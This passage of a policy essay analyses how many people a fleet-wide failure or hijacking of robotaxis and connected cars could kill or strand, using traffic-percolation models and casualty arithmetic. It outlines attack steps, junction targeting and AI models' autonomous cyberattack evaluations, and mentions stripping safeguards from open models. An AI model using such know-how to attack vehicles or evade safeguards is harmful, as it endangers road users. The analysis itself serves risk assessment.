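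For a driverless fleet, a government could require something between the two. The vehicles could refuse any update that lacks a second signature from a local operator or inspector. Tesla says its cars require two signatures. The operator could also have its own switch for cutting the maker's connection, provided the vehicles can park safely without it. These measures would slow urgent repairs, and the second signer would need the skill to examine the software, not just approve it. The purchase contract would have to include both, since an operator can hardly add them later to vehicles whose software only the maker can change. Ruter sees a similar deadline for its buses, because it expects the next generation to be more integrated and harder to secure.

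## How many people a fleet-wide failure or hijacking could harm

The US bureau that banned Chinese vehicle software did not estimate how many people a simultaneous shutdown might hurt, and few others have tried. Two state laws on advanced AI contain a number that such an estimate could be compared with, although they were written with other dangers in mind.

### Fifty people in one incident

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, concerns "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

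- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

In that incident, the model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, and adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. An earlier State Senate bill set the threshold at 100 people. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws mainly require developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report serious incidents.

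Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A driving policy would almost certainly fall outside that definition, no matter how many cars ran it. The laws could still apply to a frontier model that broke into a fleet server by itself if 51 people died as a result, because that would be an unsupervised cyberattack.

The threshold of 50 casualties is a convention, but legislators chose it for AI disasters, so it is a fair test of whether a fleet belongs in the same discussion. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, 50 deaths would mean one death for every 80 cars.

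### When stopped cars cut a city into pieces

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) models traffic just after an attacker disables many cars at once. It first uses an agent-based simulation, which calculates each car's movement separately. Simulated drivers brake or accelerate according to the gap to the car in front, and change lanes when this brings them and their neighbours closer to their preferred speeds. After 100 seconds of normal driving on a three-lane road, randomly chosen cars stop permanently.

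The simulations ranged from nearly empty roads to packed ones, and from no cars disabled to all of them. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the runs. Whether it stopped depended on the number of disabled cars per kilometre, and hardly at all on the number of working cars trying to get past. Unlike an ordinary jam, which builds up as cars queue, the blockage formed at once when disabled cars happened to line up across every lane, as in the group's 2017 simulation. The study of when scattered obstacles join up like this is called percolation theory.

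Let ρ be the number of disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, L the length of the road in kilometres and ℓ the number of lanes. Let s be 0.014 km (14 metres, or two car lengths), the smallest distance between disabled cars in neighbouring lanes that still lets another car slip between them. Then:

q = (s/L)(2 − s/L)

Chance that the road is blocked = 1 − [1 − q^(ℓ−1)]^((ρL)^ℓ)

Here q is the chance that two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes are close enough together to close both. A barrier needs one car from each lane, and there are (ρL)^ℓ ways to choose such a set. For one kilometre of road, the formula gives:

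| Disabled cars per km in each lane | Two lanes blocked | Three lanes blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

The formula matched the simulations closely and also matched a test on recorded positions of real cars. Vivek and colleagues then applied it to a street map of Manhattan. They closed streets at random, using the formula to set each street's probability of closing from its length and number of lanes, and checked which junctions a driver could still travel between. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, the street network had split into separate pieces, and the largest was no longer much bigger than the second largest.

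That density is about 10% of the cars the streets can hold, or 30% of the cars in moderately heavy traffic. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) puts the threshold at 20% of the cars on the road in rush hour, and reports that 10% would be enough to keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

No robotaxi fleet is close to the size needed to disrupt a whole city. When 2,500 cars, more than half of Waymo's national fleet, were disabled in simulations of Manhattan, over 95% of the street network stayed open. In one run, though, those cars blocked more than 70% of the roads in the area just south of Central Park. A failure across a large carmaker's vehicles could do far more damage. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made about a tenth of the vehicles registered in New York State. If every car from one of them stopped in rush hour,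 the chance of city-wide disruption would be over 40%. If every car from two of them stopped, it would be over 95%. Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing the cars' communications among separate networks. With 20 networks, a break-in at one would have less than a 10% chance of fragmenting the city.

The city model is a snapshot in which nobody tows, pushes aside or restarts a stopped car, so it is too pessimistic about anything later than the first hour or so. In the San Francisco blackout, over 96% of Waymo's long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Vivek and colleagues also left out panic, the queues that build up behind a blocked street, and attackers who choose where the cars stop, all of which would make matters worse. Robotaxis also gather where their customers are, rather than being scattered at random.

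### Queues and busy junctions

A later study of Boston did include queues. Vivek (2020), in *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, calculated how fast the number of stopped cars grows:

Growth in stopped cars per second = r × P × [1 − (N/K)²]

N is the number of cars already stopped, K is the number the city's streets can hold, r is the number that set out each second, and P is the share of routes with at least one blockage. As more cars stop, they block more streets, so P rises and the jam grows faster until the city is nearly full. In a test grid of 80 roads, blocking one road affected about 6% of routes, and blocking 40 affected about 90%.

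Vivek took the start and end points of rush-hour trips in Boston from mobile phone records and assumed that everyone used the fastest route. A single junction lay on 10% of these routes, and the most important 5% of junctions lay on almost 80% of them. After an attack on the most important junctions, stopped cars filled half of the city's road space within two to four hours. Blocking more than 5% of the junctions hardly sped this up.

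This calculation assumes that drivers never give up on a route. Real drivers would turn round, try another street or stay at home once they heard the news, so two to four hours is probably closer to a worst case than a forecast. But a few junctions plausibly carry a large share of a city's traffic, and a robotaxi's server chooses where it goes, so an intruder who controlled 500 cars in one city could send them to those junctions. The company could reduce this risk with a rule, enforced in the cars themselves, that limits how many of them may converge on one place.

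An attacker could also slow traffic without stopping any cars. *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance* (Gunter, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulated cars whose adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, had been altered to make them slow down briefly at random. Average speed fell by more than 7% in moderate congestion. A detection method based on the cars' GPS records could not tell the altered cars from ordinary ones, so the attack might continue for months. It would waste a lot of commuters' time but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

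### From a blocked street to a death

Stopped cars can cause collisions, as they did in Wuhan, but a large stoppage would probably kill more people by blocking emergency services. In the Manhattan model, nearly every junction still had an open route to a hospital and a fire station at densities below about 10 disabled cars per kilometre per lane. Access fell sharply once the road network split into disconnected parts. Much smaller stoppages can still delay ambulances. During the San Francisco blackout, a single stopped Waymo car delayed one by 40 minutes.

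Vivek and colleagues do not estimate deaths. A rough estimate could use this product:

Extra deaths = emergency calls × share that are time-critical × share delayed × added risk of death

Suppose a city of 800,000 has 300 medical emergency calls a day. In 5% of them, the patient needs treatment within minutes, and a long delay adds 20 percentage points to that patient's risk of death. These figures are invented, and the 20-point increase may be too high, because many people whose hearts stop outside a hospital die even when the ambulance is prompt.

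| Stoppage | Calls | Share delayed | Extra deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City of 800,000, six hours | 75 | half | under 1 |
| City of 8 million, six hours | 750 | all | about 8 |
| City of 8 million, 24 hours | 3,000 | all | 30 |
| The same, in a disaster that triples the calls | 9,000 | all | 90 |

On these assumptions, a stoppage would kill 50 people only if it paralysed a very large city for more than a day or happened during another disaster. Fires could raise the number, because many people can die in a crowded building if one fire engine is late. A stoppage during a disaster is plausible, because the power cut that stopped Waymo's cars also increased calls to the fire department.

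These deaths would be hard to count because each would look like an ordinary death from a heart attack or stroke. The total might become clear only when someone compared that day's deaths with those on a typical day. Lawyers could argue for years about whether the stoppage had materially contributed to more than 50 deaths.

### Rebuilding the estimate of 3,000 deaths

The best-known estimate of how many people a hijacking could kill directly is about 3,000. It comes from *Kill Switch*, a 2019 report by Consumer Watchdog, a Los Angeles advocacy group that worked on it for five months with car-industry engineers it did not name. In the report's scenario, an attacker spends weeks or months planting malicious software in one maker's cars. The software then disables the brakes and airbags in all of them at the same moment during a weekday rush hour.

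The calculation has four steps:

1. The attacker reaches 80% of the vulnerable cars. This is an assumption.
2. About 7% of them are on the road at the time, a share taken from a 2009 US travel survey.
3. Of those, 80% crash. This is also an assumption.
4. One person dies for every 200 crashes, based on NHTSA data for 2016.

Together these give 0.8 × 0.07 × 0.8 ÷ 200, or about one death per 4,500 vulnerable cars. The largest makers each sell about 3 million cars a year in the United States, so if one year's cars from one of them were vulnerable, about 670 people would die.

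Consumer Watchdog raises its estimate from 670 deaths to 3,000 by assuming a higher death rate of one per 1,000 vulnerable cars. That works out to one death for every 45 crashes instead of every 200. It argues that the airbags would be off, the attacker might steer the cars to do as much damage as possible, and hospitals and ambulances would be overwhelmed. All three reasons are plausible, but the higher rate isn't based on data.

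The scenario also takes place at rush hour, which puts the most cars on the road but slows them down. A car that loses its brakes at 15 mph is much less likely to kill anyone than one at 65. The 80% in the first step is probably the least reliable number, because over several weeks, a mechanic, a researcher or the maker would only have to notice the software in one car out of millions to start an investigation. On the other hand, the estimate covers only one model year. Cars from several model years often share software, and Consumer Watchdog points out that the total could then be several times higher.

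The industry's reply did not address the arithmetic. SecurityWeek's *Connected Cars Could be a Threat to National Security, Group Claims* reports that a spokeswoman for the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers suggested the group wanted publicity before a big hacking conference, and said carmakers were designing security into vehicles from the start. Dmitry Kurbatov of the security company Positive Technologies objected that the known car hacks were well-organised laboratory tests, not real incidents. David Barzilai of Karamba Security, which sells protection for cars, agreed that any model can be hacked with enough time and resources.

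Outside experts were more critical of the group's remedy, a 50-cent switch that would let drivers disconnect their cars from the internet. Barzilai argued that an attacker could disable the switch too. SecurityWeek notes that disconnecting a car would not stop malicious software already inside it and set to activate on a certain date, which is the attack behind the 3,000-death figure.

### The same calculation for a robotaxi fleet

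With the attacker's success rate folded into the number of cars in reach, the estimate becomes a product of four factors:

Deaths = cars in reach × share moving × share that crash × deaths per crash

Robotaxis spend much more of the day on the road than private cars do. Suppose that an attacker controls 4,000 of them and that 60% are moving. With Consumer Watchdog's other figures, 1,920 cars would crash and about 10 people would die. The table changes one or two factors at a time:

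| Case | Deaths |
| --- | --- |
| 4,000 cars, 60% moving, 80% crash, one death per 200 crashes | about 10 |
| Only 10% are moving, as they might be late at night | about 2 |
| Only 10% crash, because a separate safety controller stops the rest | about 1 |
| One death per 45 crashes | about 43 |
| 20,000 cars | about 48 |
| 20,000 cars and one death per 45 crashes | about 210 |
| 2 million private cars, 7% moving, 10% crash because most drivers keep control | about 70 |

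The fleet of 4,000 would cause 50 deaths only if one person died for every 38 crashes, which is about five times the ordinary rate. That is possible if the cars are moving fast and their safety systems are off. But nearly everything would have to go right for the attacker, and robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, which reduces the number of deaths. The planned fleet of 20,000 would reach 50 deaths at close to the ordinary rate.

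The legal definition is easier to meet because it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. If we assume four people were seriously injured for each one who died, the case with about 10 deaths would have about 48 casualties, almost enough to count as a catastrophe under California law.

An attack could also meet the definition's other threshold, $1 billion in property damage, without hurting anyone. Destroying all 4,488 of Waymo's cars would do about $670 million in damage if each is worth $150,000, which is a guess. But a malicious update that permanently damaged one $500 computer in each of two million private cars would do $1 billion in damage. This is probably the easiest way for an attack on vehicles to meet the definition, and a faulty update could do the same damage by accident.

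The share of cars that crash is the factor that designers can change most. An intruder who could send only the fleet server's normal commands would cause few crashes. To crash anywhere near 80% of the cars, an intruder would have to control the steering and brakes and get past any separate safety controller. Lowering the share from 80% to 10% would save as many lives as removing seven eighths of the fleet.

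Average deaths per crash understate how many people an attacker could kill by targeting crowds. In Nice in 2016, a man drove a 19-tonne lorry into people celebrating Bastille Day and killed 86. The attack passed the threshold with one vehicle and no shared software. This counts against the claim that a single machine can do only limited harm, and it is another reason to worry that the US vehicle rule does not cover heavy trucks. A hijacked fleet could not repeat Nice thousands of times, because most vehicles are nowhere near a dense crowd at any given moment, but the few that are near one could kill more people than all the others combined.

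### What an attacker would have to do

Someone who wanted to cause such an attack would have to complete several steps, and researchers have already done some of them separately:

1. Find a flaw that many vehicles share, as Valasek and Miller did in the Jeep.
2. Find a route to many of them at once, as Hughes did through Tesla's server.
3. Get from there to the engine, brakes or steering, as Kaspersky's researchers say they could have done at an unnamed carmaker.
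4. Prepare thousands of vehicles without anyone noticing, as the SolarWinds intruders did with office computers.
5. Be willing to kill strangers, which none of these researchers was.

The steps are not independent, because a team with the skill and money for the hardest one would probably manage the others too. Kaspersky's researchers seem to have completed the first three at the same company. Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities would therefore give too low an estimate. If each had a 20% chance of success, for example, multiplying would imply that all five succeed about once in 3,000 attempts.

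Nobody is known to have carried out a mass hijacking in the eleven years since the Jeep hack. This record is good evidence only against attacks more frequent than about one every four years. If attacks happened at random at that rate, there would still be a 6% chance of eleven years without one.

Existing evidence is far from enough to settle whether robotaxis do more good than harm. Waymo's present fleet saves an estimated 1.9 lives a year. Hijackings that each killed 43 people would cancel that benefit if they happened more often than about once every 23 years. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take more than 60 years without an attack, and large robotaxi fleets have existed for only a few years.

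The better reasons to expect such attacks to be rare are that few people want to kill strangers this way and even fewer know how. Advances in AI are weakening the second reason.

### The falling cost of a break-in

The UK's AI Security Institute tests how much of a cyberattack AI models can carry out by themselves on simulated company networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one 32-step attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. The next best model completed an average of 16 steps.

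OpenAI's models have also become better at carrying out whole attacks. In one test by the security company Irregular, a model has to plan an attack, adapt it and recover from failed steps. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A real company would probably be harder to attack than a test network. AISI's test networks, for example, have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

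Irregular also tested how well models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, a skill more directly relevant to vehicles. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category, which Irregular calls "elite."

Progress has also been faster than the institute expected. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the length would grow less than threefold at the earlier rate and about sixfold at the newer one.

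To control a car's brakes, an attacker has to understand unusual chips and usually needs a real vehicle to test on. But the routes that reach the most cars have often run through ordinary company systems, such as the employee portal at Subaru or the contractor's web application that Kaspersky found. AI probably reduces the effort most for attacks on these company systems, which are what turn an attack on one car into an attack on a fleet.

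AI companies can refuse to help with attacks, but this protection may not last long. Anyone can download open models and remove their safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, these models have caught up with the best closed models of four months earlier, at a fraction of the cost. AISI cautions that this progress does not show whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026.

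Defenders can use the same tools, often before attackers get them. A robotaxi company could have an AI model attack its servers every night and repair whatever it finds by morning. Makers of cheap alarms and owners of old cars will find it much harder to keep up, because some flaws in these products take months or years to repair. For a well-run fleet, the tools could raise or lower the overall risk. But the quiet years since 2015 are much weaker evidence about the next ten, because attacks in that period required rare experts.

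### Identical weapons

Armed forces have enemies who would be willing to take the fifth step. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, argued that identical autonomous weapons could all fail together. Soldiers, like drivers, tend to make different mistakes from one another, and a soldier who sees something is wrong can hold fire. Scharre warned that a software error, a hack or an enemy who had learned how to trick the weapons might cause large numbers of them to attack their own side. The harm would depend on how much damage they could do before a human stopped them.

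A fault would have to affect far fewer armed drones than robotaxis to kill the same number of people. Armed drones are designed to kill, so one that attacks the wrong person can do so without any other malfunction, whereas a robotaxi kills someone only if its driving goes badly wrong. If 500 armed drones shared a fault that made a tenth of them attack the wrong people, and each attack killed one person, 50 people would die.

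Armies have good reason to avoid weapons that might kill their own troops, which should lead them to test the weapons carefully and limit what they can do. A Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, they must stop or ask a human operator. Such limits reduce the damage from a shared fault but do not make the weapons less likely to fail together. Testing helps less against an enemy, who will look for situations the tests left out.

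Commanders could use a staged rollout, launching a few drones first and waiting to see what they do. This would catch many shared faults but give up much of the advantage of attacking with hundreds at once.
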